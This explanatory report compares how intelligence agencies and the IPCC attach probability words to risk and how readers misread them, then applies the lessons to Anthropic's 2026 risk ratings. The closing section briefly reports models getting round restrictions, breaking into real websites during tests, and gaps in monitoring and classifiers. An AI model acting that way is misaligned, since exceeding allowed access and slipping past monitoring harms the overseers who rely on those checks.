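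| US terms | US band | UK terms | UK band (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to below 50% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely; probable | 55–75% |
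| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to below 100% |

ODNI gives two terms for each band and strongly encourages analysts to use only one set. Analysts who mix the sets must tell readers that the two terms for a band mean the same thing. Otherwise, someone who saw "unlikely" on one page and "improbable" on the next might look for a difference.

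The American bands touch each other, so every probability from 1% to 99% has a term, and a probability of exactly 20% has two. The British bands have gaps, so an analyst who thinks the chance is 22% has to decide whether it is closer to 20% ("highly unlikely") or 25% ("unlikely"). The gaps should make neighbouring terms easier to tell apart, but they leave no term for a chance of exactly 50%.

The two countries also use the same words differently. A 42% chance is "unlikely" in an American report and a "realistic possibility" in a British one. NATO's scale, which Mandel and Irwin reproduce, defines "unlikely" as 10 to 40%, so a 15% chance is "unlikely" to NATO but "very unlikely" to the Americans and "highly unlikely" to the British.

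The UK government uses words rather than numbers because most intelligence judgements aren't based on quantitative data, and a figure like 55% might look more precise than it is. The yardstick is also meant to stop analysts from writing sentences like "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which sound like judgements but don't commit the writer to anything.

Both countries treat confidence separately from likelihood. British analysts rate their confidence high, moderate or low after considering how good their information is, how rigorously they have analysed it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. American analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, but they can use two sentences, as in this invented example: "An attack this year is unlikely. We have low confidence in this judgement because it depends on a single source."

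### Do readers use the scales?

Mandel and Irwin tested NATO's scale on 1,202 people in Canada and the United States. Participants saw the scale, then read an invented intelligence forecast about whether half of a group of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive. Depending on the participant, the forecast gave the probability as a word, such as "likely", as the word's range, or as both. Participants could look at the scale again before the questions began, but not while they answered.

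When participants who had seen the full scale were asked what probability the analyst meant, the share whose best estimate fell inside NATO's band was:

| What the forecast contained | Best estimate inside the band |
|---|---|
| Word only | 40% |
| Word and range | 69% |
| Range only | 69% |

When people saw only the word, their median reading was about 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". More than a third of their answers were within a point of 50%, compared with 9% when the range was beside the word. Some of these people may have been using 50% to mean "I don't know". Those who chose to look at the scale again did better, but not as well as people who saw the range beside the word.

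Another group saw a version of the scale that listed the words in order without numbers. Their best estimates were about as close to NATO's bands as those of people who had seen the full version, so showing readers a table of numbers once, at the start, did very little. In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, the US bands also worked much better in brackets beside the word than in a separate table.

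But even with the range in the sentence, three in ten people gave a best estimate outside it. They had all passed a check that they were reading the instructions, so carelessness may not explain all of this. Adding the word to the range didn't help, since people did just as well with the range alone.

Professional analysts don't necessarily read probability words as their own agencies define them. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues built a scale from how 34 Canadian analysts used eight terms, and tested it on 27 British analysts. The British analysts' readings fell within the new scale's ranges 79% of the time, compared with 53% for the American scale and 56% for the one Defence Intelligence then used.

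For most terms, the British analysts' interpretations fitted the American scale better than the British one. Defence Intelligence then defined "unlikely" as 15 to 20%, but its analysts' best estimates of the word's meaning averaged 28%, which is within the American range of 20 to 45%. Britain's current range of 25 to 35% fits their interpretations much better, and the UK government says academic research informed its choice of terms and ranges.

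The 79% figure comes from a small group. The new scale's top and bottom bands were also wider than the American ones, so more answers were bound to fall inside them, and agreement would be perfect if every word were defined as 0 to 100%.

The Canadian analysts barely distinguished between the lowest terms. On average, they thought "remote chance" best fitted a probability of 23% and "very unlikely" 19%, and Ho and colleagues concluded that the two were practically synonyms. On the American scale, "remote" is 1 to 5% and "very unlikely" is 5 to 20%. An agency can define the terms this way, but it can't rely on readers to make the distinction without the definitions.

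### Do analysts use them?

In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst recalls that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they worked on used the American scale. The analyst blames the number of bands and proposes four instead of seven. This is one person's experience, but even the article departs from the official definitions, using "unlikely" for anything below 30% when the official band is 20 to 45%.

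The January 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US presidential election is a better-documented example. It reproduced a scale with fourteen terms in seven groups, but Friedman and colleagues point out that none of these terms appeared in the key judgements. The agencies used confidence levels instead. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that President Putin had wanted to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency (NSA) had "moderate confidence".

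Readers couldn't tell what the agencies disagreed about. The NSA may have thought the claim was less probable than the others did, or equally probable but not as well supported. "We assess" may also have been meant to convey the likelihood, in which case readers learned only that the claim was more likely than not.

### The bin Laden estimates

People can confuse likelihood with confidence even when they use numbers. In spring 2011, US officials debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Their probability estimates ranged from 30 or 40% to 95%. President Obama found the discussion confusing and treated the odds as roughly even.

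The evidence was circumstantial, and some of the disagreement was probably about how far to trust it. Suppose two advisers agree that the chance is 90% if they are interpreting the evidence correctly and 10% if they aren't. The first is 90% sure of the interpretation, so her estimate is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%. The second is 50% sure, so his is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%.

Both numbers are sensible, and each already includes the adviser's doubts about the evidence. If the second adviser says "50%, and I'm not very confident", and the president lowers the figure to 30% because the adviser sounds unsure, the president has counted the same doubt twice.

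If the president had to decide that day, he needed only the probability. The advisers' confidence in their estimates would have helped him decide whether to wait. If they expected another month of surveillance to change their estimates a lot, waiting might have been worth the risk that bin Laden would leave. If they expected to learn nothing new, he had less reason to wait.

The advisers were already using percentages, so a scale of probability words wouldn't have solved this problem. They needed a shared rule for where to express doubts about the evidence. *From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate* (Jackisch, 2026) proposes one in which the analyst starts from the base rate and the level of confidence determines how far the estimate can move from it. With a base rate of 10%, an analyst's own judgement of 70%, and a confidence level that justified going half the distance, the final estimate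 would be 40%. The method needs comparable past cases, which AI developers don't have for catastrophes.

### Scoring a forecast

Bin Laden was in the compound, so the officials who gave high numbers did better on this question. The Brier score measures how much better by taking the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

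| Forecast | Score if bin Laden is there | Score if he isn't |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 | (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025 |
| 50% | (0.50 − 1)² = 0.25 | (0.50 − 0)² = 0.25 |
| 40% | (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36 | (0.40 − 0)² = 0.16 |

The score is useful only as an average over many forecasts, because a forecaster who says 95% about everything will sometimes score very well on a single one.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of an event is 80%. If she says 80%, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. It worsens to 0.20 if she exaggerates and says 100%, and to 0.25 if she hedges and says 50%.

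### Were the forecasts accurate?

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit made over about six years. The unit's reports gave numbers beside probability words, such as "very unlikely" followed by 1/10. Experts on each subject determined whether the events had happened.

The forecasts were very good. About 94% of them were on the right side of 50%, and their average Brier score was 0.074. Forecasting the events' overall frequency every time would have scored 0.240.

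The analysts were too cautious. Events they called 90% likely happened more often than that, and events they called 10% likely happened less often. Mandel and Barnes found that changing 9/10 to 10/10, 3/4 to 9/10, and so on would have cut the typical gap between the forecasts and the actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They chose the correction to fit these same forecasts, so it might not work as well on new ones. Nobody could have discovered the excess caution if the unit had written only "very likely".

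The numbers made the unit's accuracy measurable, but this doesn't mean they caused it. Mandel and Barnes had no comparison group of similar analysts who worked without numbers, and the unit may simply have been good at its job.

About 20% of the numerical forecasts still couldn't be checked against a clear outcome, usually because the analysts hadn't defined the event precisely enough. Roughly 16% of forecasts had no number because they used words such as "could" or "might", which the unit considered too vague to translate. Mandel and Barnes checked whether leaving out both groups had made the results look better than they were. Including the unclear outcomes raised the average score to 0.090, and counting each "could" or "might" as 50% raised it to 0.097, but both scores are still good.

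### What do analysts lose by rounding to a word?

A word with a fixed range conveys less than the forecaster's numerical estimate. If an analyst puts two events at 6% and 19%, both are "very unlikely" on the American scale, and the reader can't tell that the analyst thinks one is about three times as probable as the other. Defenders of probability words reply that nobody can predict world politics precisely enough for such differences to mean anything.

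Friedman and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people in forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The questions covered topics such as elections, economic growth in China and North Korean nuclear tests. The researchers rounded the participants' percentages into a few groups, as if the participants had used words instead, and checked whether accuracy fell.

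The researchers rounded forecasts into two groups (to imitate phrases such as "we believe"), three groups (to imitate confidence levels) and seven groups (to imitate the official scale). Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. The loss of accuracy was not limited to extreme probabilities, events in the near future, or forecasters who were especially educated or good with numbers. Nor did rounding improve accuracy by making overconfident forecasts less extreme.

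This is strong evidence against the claim that the extra precision is meaningless. It doesn't address the British worry that readers will take a figure too literally, because the study measured how accurate the forecasts were, not how readers understood them.

The Brier score can also understate the harm of rounding for rare events. If the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (p − q)². The first term is unavoidable, and the second is the penalty for being wrong. A forecaster who says 3%, the middle of the lowest American band, when the true probability is 0.1% gets a penalty of only 0.029², or about 0.0008. But if the event would kill 10,000 people, that error raises the estimate of expected deaths from 10 to 300.

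### What could AI developers copy?

Kent's question to his own board would be the easiest practice for a developer to copy. Before a company publishes a report that calls a risk "very low", everyone who approves the wording could privately write down the probability they have in mind. If the answers ranged from 0.01% to 5%, the company would know that its staff had agreed on the wording but not on the size of the risk. It could do this in an afternoon, without adopting a scale or publishing any number.

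Readers of risk reports are in a weaker position than readers of intelligence because most of them can't ask what a word was meant to convey. The State Department chairman discovered the problem with "serious possibility" by asking one of the authors. A regulator or an outside reviewer such as METR may be able to do the same. Even readers who can ask may not do so, as Kennedy apparently thought he knew what the Joint Chiefs meant by "a fair chance." A public document therefore has to include the definition, and the experiments suggest that it should appear beside the word.

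AI developers would find scoring harder to copy, because catastrophes are too rare to give them a track record. Brier scores would barely separate good forecasts from bad ones. Suppose one developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.01%. After ten years without one, their average Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.00000001. Both scores are nearly perfect, although one of the developers may have been wrong by a factor of a hundred.

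Even when developers forecast smaller, more frequent events, they have more control over the outcome than intelligence analysts do. Mandel and Barnes note that analysts don't make policy or intervene in the events they forecast, so they have to get the forecast itself right. An AI company that forecasts a 20% chance that someone will steal its model can tighten its security the next day. If nobody steals the model, the forecast may still have been correct for the security that existed when the company made it. To score such forecasts fairly, a developer would have to record which safeguards each one assumed and when those safeguards changed.

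## How does the IPCC separate likelihood from confidence?

American intelligence analysts may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, but IPCC authors often do. In 2013 they assessed climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, quote the finding, which covers three outcomes:

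| Eventual warming | Likelihood | Band | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 4.5°C | Likely | 66–100% | High |
| Below 1°C | Extremely unlikely | 0–5% | High |
| Above 6°C | Very unlikely | 0–10% | Medium |

Warming above 6°C is improbable, but the evidence for that judgement is weaker than for the other two. Readers couldn't learn both the probability and the strength of the evidence from a single rating such as "very low risk".

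### The two scales

IPCC authors first judge the evidence, even if they will later give a probability. They rate it "limited", "medium" or "robust" according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate the agreement about it "low", "medium" or "high". If one small test suggests that an AI model can't design a pathogen, and nobody disputes the result, the evidence is limited but agreement is high. If ten teams run careful tests and draw opposite conclusions, there is plenty of evidence but agreement is low.

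Authors then combine the two ratings into a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". Mastrandrea and colleagues give no formula for this. Confidence should rise as evidence and agreement improve, but two teams could assign different confidence levels to the same pair of ratings.

The likelihood scale consists of probability words with numerical bands. Authors use the terms marked with an asterisk only occasionally.

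| Term | Band | Opposite term | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% | Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Unlikely | 0–33% |

In the middle are "about as likely as not" (33 to 66%) and, occasionally, "more likely than not" (above 50%).

Because the bands overlap, several terms can fit the same probability. Authors are supposed to choose the most informative term, so "unlikely" normally suggests that they couldn't justify "very unlikely".

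### From the evidence to the final wording

The climate sensitivity finding shows how the guidance works in practice, although the authors' real discussions may have been less orderly.

Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each author write down a private estimate before the group discusses a finding, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. Sherman Kent polled his board in much the same way, but only after it had published its estimate.

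IPCC authors then assess the evidence. For climate sensitivity, they had observations of recent climate change, climate models and analyses of feedbacks, and evidence about ancient climates. Evidence is generally most robust when several independent lines of good research support the same conclusion.

Next, they decide how precise they can be. Here they could give a range of temperatures, so they were supposed to give its likelihood too if they could. They also gave likelihoods for temperatures well outside the range. Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage this because an improbable outcome can matter a great deal if it would be very damaging.

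Finally, the authors decide whether to mention confidence. They may leave it out if it is "high" or "very high", so a likelihood stated without a confidence level implies good evidence. They therefore had to include "medium confidence" in the finding but could have left out the two "high confidence" labels. In the chapter itself, they must also explain how they reached each judgement.

Even this careful wording leaves some probabilities unspecified. Suppose the chance of warming between 1.5 and 4.5°C is exactly 66%, the lowest that "likely" allows. Of the other 34%, at most 5% is below 1°C and at most 10% is above 6°C, so at least 19% is between 1 and 1.5°C or between 4.5 and 6°C. A government worried about 5°C of warming can't tell from the finding how probable that is.

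### When should authors give no likelihood?

Authors should give a likelihood only if they can at least estimate a range or a probability. Mastrandrea and colleagues distinguish six cases:

| What the authors know | What they should report |
|---|---|
| The quantity is ambiguous, or they poorly understand what drives it | Evidence and agreement only |
| Whether it will rise or fall, but not by how much | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
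| Its rough size, to within a factor of ten or so | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
| A range | A likelihood or probability if possible, otherwise confidence |
| The probability of an event or outcome | A likelihood, with high or very high confidence |
| The probability of every possible value | The full set of probabilities, or percentiles |

In the first three cases, authors shouldn't use words like "unlikely". If the evidence is overwhelming, they can state a finding as fact with no qualifier.

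An AI developer that adopted these rules might have to withdraw some of its probability words. If Anthropic's staff, for example, couldn't agree on even a rough range for the chance of a catastrophe, they would have to write something like "limited evidence, medium agreement" instead of "very unlikely". That would sound less reassuring but describe their knowledge more accurately.

### Do readers interpret the likelihood terms correctly?

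*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) describes the experiment that Smithson and colleagues later reanalysed. The 223 volunteers from an American university read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, four of them slightly altered. For each sentence, they gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the authors meant. Some saw no definitions, some could click to open the IPCC's table of probability bands, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each probability term.

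The median best estimates were:

| Term | IPCC band | No numbers in the sentence | Numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers in the sentence, people interpreted the extreme terms as much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. A quarter of readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Printing the numbers cut the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's bands from 53% to 41% overall, and from 67% to 53% for "very likely".

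The table of definitions helped only a little. People's whole range, from lowest to highest estimate, fell inside the IPCC's band 6% of the time without the table and 14% of the time with it. These figures exclude "more likely than not", which wasn't in the table.

The results for "very unlikely" probably exaggerate the problem. Budescu and colleagues averaged each person's answers over three sentences, including the confusing double negative about heat waves. Someone who answered 5% for two of the sentences and 90% for the double negative would average 33%, well outside the band, despite understanding the phrase.

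A much larger study in 2014 had almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. Its lead author summarises it in a paper for an IPCC meeting (Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). One group read eight IPCC sentences and had the table of definitions. The other always saw the numbers beside the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The share of estimates that agreed with the IPCC's definitions was:

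| Term | Separate table | Numbers beside the word |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |

Agreement roughly doubled for the two extreme terms, but almost two-thirds of the estimates for each were still outside the band. The numbers also made people's readings more alike across languages.

These shares are much lower than the 82% that Wintle and colleagues found when they printed the American bands in brackets. The studies used different sentences and participants, but the IPCC's narrower bands for "very likely" and "very unlikely" probably explain part of the gap.

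Budescu therefore recommends redrawing the IPCC's bands to fit how people already use the words. When he and his colleagues tried this on the Australian and British answers, agreement rose from 26% to around 40%, about as much as the printed numbers achieved. However, readers learn less about what the writer thinks from wider bands.

Writers who know more can also print a range narrower than the band. In the 2009 experiment, some people saw ranges five or ten percentage points wide. The ranges they then gave for "very likely" were typically 11 points wide, compared with 23 for people who saw the IPCC's standard ranges. An AI developer could likewise write "very unlikely (1 to 3%)" for one danger and "very unlikely (below 10%)" for another, and readers would probably notice the difference.

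### What does "low confidence" mean?

In an IPCC report, "low confidence" means that the evidence is weak or disputed, and the event could still be quite probable. This differs from everyday English, where "I have low confidence that the train will be on time" means that it will probably be late.

If the evidence about future rainfall in a region is very thin, an IPCC author could have low confidence that rainfall will increase and also low confidence that it won't. The two outcomes can't both be unlikely, because their probabilities must add up to 100%. A reader who sees only the first statement and takes "low confidence" to mean "unlikely" will wrongly conclude that rainfall probably won't increase.

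The IPCC once used "confidence" in roughly its everyday sense. Its guidance for the 2007 report defined each confidence level numerically, by how likely a statement was to be correct. Mastrandrea and colleagues kept the same five terms in 2010 but removed the numbers, so someone who learned the old definitions could easily misread a later report.

An AI developer could cause a dangerous misunderstanding by writing "We have low confidence that this model can help build a biological weapon." Most readers would find this reassuring, but in the IPCC's sense it would mean the developer had little good evidence for the claim, perhaps because it had barely tested the model.

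When a likelihood is already in the sentence, weak confidence seems to push readers towards 50%. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed IPCC authors in 2018. They asked what range of probabilities best represented "likely" and "very unlikely", each with either high or medium confidence. With medium confidence, both ends of the range moved towards 50%, and fewer ranges fell inside the IPCC's bands:

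| Likelihood term | With high confidence | With medium confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | 50% | 18% |
| Very unlikely | 42% | 20% |

"Low confidence" could therefore mislead people in opposite directions. "Low confidence that the model is dangerous" may make danger sound improbable, while "It is very unlikely that the model is dangerous (low confidence)" may make danger sound more probable than "very unlikely" alone would. Kause and colleagues didn't test "low confidence", and their participants were experts, so the effect on ordinary readers is uncertain.

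If "very unlikely" already reflects the weak evidence, a reader who moves the probability towards 50% counts the same doubt twice, as the president did in the bin Laden example.

Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to use "low" and "very low" confidence only for matters of major concern, and to explain carefully why they are using them. Writers can avoid most of the confusion between low confidence and low likelihood by describing the evidence directly. For example, readers are unlikely to mistake "We have tested this for only two weeks" for "this is improbable".

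### Do authors apply the scales consistently?

The survey also shows that many IPCC authors don't follow the guidance closely. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should report that without giving a confidence level. Only 12% of the experts did so, and the rest chose a level. The experts' ranges for "very unlikely" were about 16 percentage points wide on average, compared with 10 points in the guidance.

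Practice also varies between disciplines. Among physical scientists, 81% said they followed the confidence guidance always or very frequently, compared with about half of the engineers, life scientists and social scientists. One participant objected to being "shoehorned" into language that doesn't suit research on human choices and values. The respondents were a fairly small group of volunteers, and some questions received answers from only 16 physical scientists.

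*Confident, likely, or both?* (Janzwood, 2020) examines three special reports that the IPCC published after its 2013–14 assessment, and notes criticism that the differences between the confidence and likelihood scales remain unclear. According to Kause and colleagues, some authors Janzwood interviewed treated confidence and likelihood as interchangeable, while others treated confidence as a judgement about how good a likelihood estimate was. A reader who sees "likely (medium confidence)" can't tell which of these meanings was intended.

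A company would have fewer authors to train than the IPCC, but its cybersecurity engineers, biologists and policy staff might differ in much the same way.

### Is the language too cautious or too hard to read?

Herrando-Pérez and colleagues counted 3,191 confidence and likelihood terms in the IPCC's 2013 report on physical science. In the summary for policymakers, 59% of the confidence terms were between "low" and "medium", and 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". The strongest terms, such as "virtually certain", made up at most 8% in any part of the report. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues call this tone "remarkably conservative", given how strongly scientists agree that people are changing the climate, and blame the guidance, the complexity of the research and political pressure.

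However, the count leaves out the IPCC's firmest findings, because authors can state those as facts with no qualifier. The range for "likely" also extends to 100%, so the word isn't always a cautious estimate.

Governments approve each summary line by line, which puts political pressure on the wording. *Uncertainty* describes how the Saudi delegate at the 2021 meeting objected to the word "unequivocally" in a sentence about human influence on the climate. One of the scientists in charge replied that it was a statement of fact, and the delegates eventually agreed on a compromise. Germany, by contrast, asked why the authors had called one outcome "virtually certain" instead of stating it as fact. The authors explained that natural variation could temporarily hide the effect.

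Cautious wording makes the danger sound smaller in a climate report, because climate scientists mostly claim that there is a danger. It would make the danger sound bigger in an AI risk report, because AI developers mostly claim that their models are safe. For example, a developer who writes "unlikely" instead of "very unlikely" makes harm sound more probable.

Readability is a more serious problem. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* (2014) examines a long IPCC sentence about tipping points, thresholds beyond which the climate could change abruptly. Its two main claims are that nobody knows exactly how much warming would trigger such changes and that the risk grows as the planet warms. The sentence ends with "(medium confidence)", and readers can't tell whether that applies to both claims or only to the second. A developer could avoid this by putting one claim in each sentence.

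Plainer prose also has problems. The Royal Society and the US National Academy of Sciences described the same danger without calibrated terms, writing that major abrupt changes "cannot be ruled out" and are "considered unlikely in this century". Readers have to guess how probable the changes are and how strong the evidence is. David Spiegelhalter, a statistician who studies how the public understands risk, told Future Earth that he had a lot of sympathy with the IPCC's efforts to communicate both.

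The overlapping bands also have critics, including Budescu, who wants each probability to have exactly one term, which would make the scale easier to learn. The argument for overlap is that authors sometimes know only one end of a range. If a team is sure that a probability is above 66% but can't tell whether it is above 90%, "likely" is accurate on the IPCC's scale but might be false on a scale that defined it as 66 to 90%.

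### Low likelihood and high impact

The IPCC has long had to describe events that would be disastrous but probably won't happen, as AI developers now do. In 2007, for example, it said a "large abrupt transition" in the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north was "very unlikely" during the twenty-first century. Budescu and colleagues pointed out that readers might disagree about what counts as large and abrupt, and what "very unlikely" means.

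Kause and colleagues' survey used a later version of the finding, in which an "abrupt transition or collapse" remained very unlikely in the twenty-first century "for the scenarios considered (high confidence)". The IPCC had now specified the event a little better, limited the claim to certain scenarios and rated the evidence. A developer could make the same changes to a sentence such as "It is very unlikely that this model will contribute to a catastrophe", but "very unlikely" would still cover any probability from 0 to 10%, a very wide range for a disaster.

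Authors may also leave out a danger because they can't estimate it. In the 2007 report, they excluded rapid changes in polar ice sheet flow from their assessment but noted the omission. Anyone who planned sea defences from the remaining projections could have built them too low. The 2010 guidance encourages authors to describe extreme outcomes in words when they can't put numbers on them.

Even when authors include such an event, readers can dismiss it because its likelihood is low. James Painter, who has studied how journalists report climate risks, told Future Earth that policymakers may pay more attention if they hear that scientists have high confidence that an improbable event would have major impacts. The confidence in his example applies to the event's impacts, not its probability. Unless writers make clear which claim a confidence level applies to, readers may think scientists are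 highly confident that the event will happen.

### What is changing for the Seventh Assessment Report?

The IPCC is now working on its Seventh Assessment Report, and there is no sign yet of a new scale. IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a briefing for a February workshop on assessment methods, still refers to the 2010 guidance for confidence statements. It suggests supplementing that guidance with GRADE, a framework for rating how certain scientific evidence is, typically by checking for biased studies, conflicting results, indirect evidence, imprecise estimates and unpublished findings. The panel hasn't endorsed the briefing.

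*Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (Miersch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar change for research on the effects of climate policies. Authors would base their confidence on systematic reviews, so that outsiders could follow how they reached it. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues describe an earlier proposal to keep the likelihood scale but replace the confidence scale with five terms for the state of scientific understanding: "limited", "emerging", "medium", "divergent" and "robust". Readers would be less likely to mistake these terms for probabilities, for example by reading "emerging" as "improbable".

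Governments also put off a decision on a proposed expert meeting about high-impact events and tipping points, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Delays and Disagreements*. Experts reviewed the first draft of the physical science report between August and October 2026, on a timetable the IPCC (2026) announced in July. In early December, governments agreed on a 2027 budget but again postponed talks on when to publish the assessment (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026).

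## What did Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" tell readers?

In February 2026, Anthropic called the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". In April, it rated the risk from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August, it raised the rating to "low".

Anthropic said the risk had already gone up in April, when the main rating stayed the same. Mythos Preview seemed to be its best-aligned model so far, but it was also much more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, was better at getting round restrictions, and did more of its work without supervision. Anthropic had also found errors in its training, monitoring, testing and security. It didn't think these errors made Mythos Preview a significant danger, but it wrote that more capable models would need higher standards.

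Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" in August, though its best estimate of the risk may not have risen. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic's reason, "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". Anthropic added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain overall. Someone who followed only the main rating would think that nothing happened in April and that the danger grew in August, but Anthropic's explanations are compatible with almost the opposite.

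In August, Anthropic also said that its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons should have been "low", because it had since discovered the gap in its biological classifiers. Anthropic thinks this gap is very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, but that it makes other undiscovered problems more likely.

Anthropic's policy requires another risk report by February 2027. Until then, "low" remains the company-wide rating for misalignment.

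### Was Anthropic rating the same thing each time?

The models and the definition of the threat both changed between the three ratings:

| | February | April | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main models | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 |
| What the models might make more likely | "Catastrophic outcomes" | "Significantly harmful outcomes" | "Significantly harmful outcomes" |
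| Innocent mistakes | Included | Excluded | Excluded |
| Rating | Very low but not negligible | Very low, but higher than for previous models | Low |

In its February report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic counted "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations" as part of the threat. From April, it counted only actions that went against its published principles for Claude or were otherwise plainly undesirable. If a model deletes the results of a safety test because it misreads a file name, the deletion would count under the February definition but probably not the April one. If the model deletes them to finish its task faster, knowing that it shouldn't, that would count under both.

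Leaving out mistakes should lower the rated risk. Replacing "catastrophic" with "significantly harmful" should raise it, if Anthropic meant to include smaller harms. The chapter title in the company-wide report also changed, from "Sabotage" in February to "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" in August. Readers can't tell whether these changes together raised or lowered the rating, or by how much.

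The ratings for Mythos 5 allow a better comparison. In June, Anthropic's corrected system card described Mythos 5's alignment risk as "very low". Two months later, Anthropic rated Mythos 5 and Model 2 jointly as "low". Model 2 was somewhat more capable, which might explain part of the increase, but Anthropic attributed the increase to the incidents.

### Did the estimate rise, or did the range widen?

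Anthropic may have changed "very low" to "low" because its best estimate of the risk went up, because the range of risks it considered plausible got wider, or both. The rating combines likelihood and confidence in one word, so readers can't tell which of these happened.

A wider range can be a good reason to raise a rating. Suppose a developer's staff think that the true risk of a catastrophe is most probably 0.1%, but that it could be ten times higher or lower. After some disturbing incidents, they still think 0.1% is the most probable value, but they now think they could be wrong by a factor of a hundred:

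| Possible true risk | Its probability before the incidents | Its probability after the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 60% |
| 1% | 10% | 15% |
| 10% | 0% | 5% |
| **Average risk** | **0.18%** | **0.71%** |

The average is the sum of each possible risk multiplied by its probability. It has almost quadrupled, even though the most probable value hasn't moved and the staff think they are as likely to have overestimated the risk as underestimated it. An overestimate would be off by less than 0.1 percentage points, while an underestimate could be off by almost 10.

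The average matters because it is the overall chance of a catastrophe. Out of 100,000 developers in the first situation, about 181 would have one. In the second situation, about 712 would, including 500 of the 5,000 developers whose true risk was 10%. If "very low" meant anything below 0.5%, the correct rating would have changed to "low".

In August, as thezvi notes, Anthropic again defined risk as expected harm, which is an average of this kind. Greater uncertainty could therefore have justified a higher rating even if the most probable level of risk had not changed. It would not have justified the change if the rating described only the most probable level.

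In its August chapter on automated research, Anthropic also rated the risk "low", but it stated its extra uncertainty separately instead of building it into the rating. It was "less confident in this assessment" than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests could no longer measure improvements in its models, Axios reported. The "low" rating for misalignment already included the extra uncertainty, so a reader who raised both estimates to allow for uncertainty might count it twice for misalignment.

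The rating also hid a disagreement among Anthropic's staff. Claude's review of the misalignment chapter called the decision to raise the rating "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. They may have disagreed about the size of the risk, or only about whether uncertainty should affect the choice of word.

### How did people read the change?

Most early coverage led with the higher misalignment rating, according to The Next Web. Axios reported that the risks of the most serious harms were still low, but not as low as in the previous report. It mentioned the cybersecurity incidents but not Anthropic's view that its arguments probably still supported "very low". SiliconANGLE's headline was *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and the OECD's AI-generated summary also mentioned the concerns. Someone who read only this coverage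 would probably think that Anthropic had found its models more dangerous than before.

Other readers got a different explanation. A news story on Webull, a trading platform, attributed the change partly to "greater uncertainty". The Next Web wrote that Anthropic "raised the number to reflect uncertainty, not new evidence", although Anthropic hadn't published a number.

The incidents were new evidence about how far to trust Anthropic's arguments. If a homeowner discovers that the smoke alarm has had a dead battery for months, that doesn't suggest the house is on fire, but the alarm's silence is no longer a good reason to think it isn't. thezvi makes a similar point about Anthropic's monitoring. He asks whether the company would notice a misbehaving model, given how long it took to notice that its models had broken into real websites during tests.

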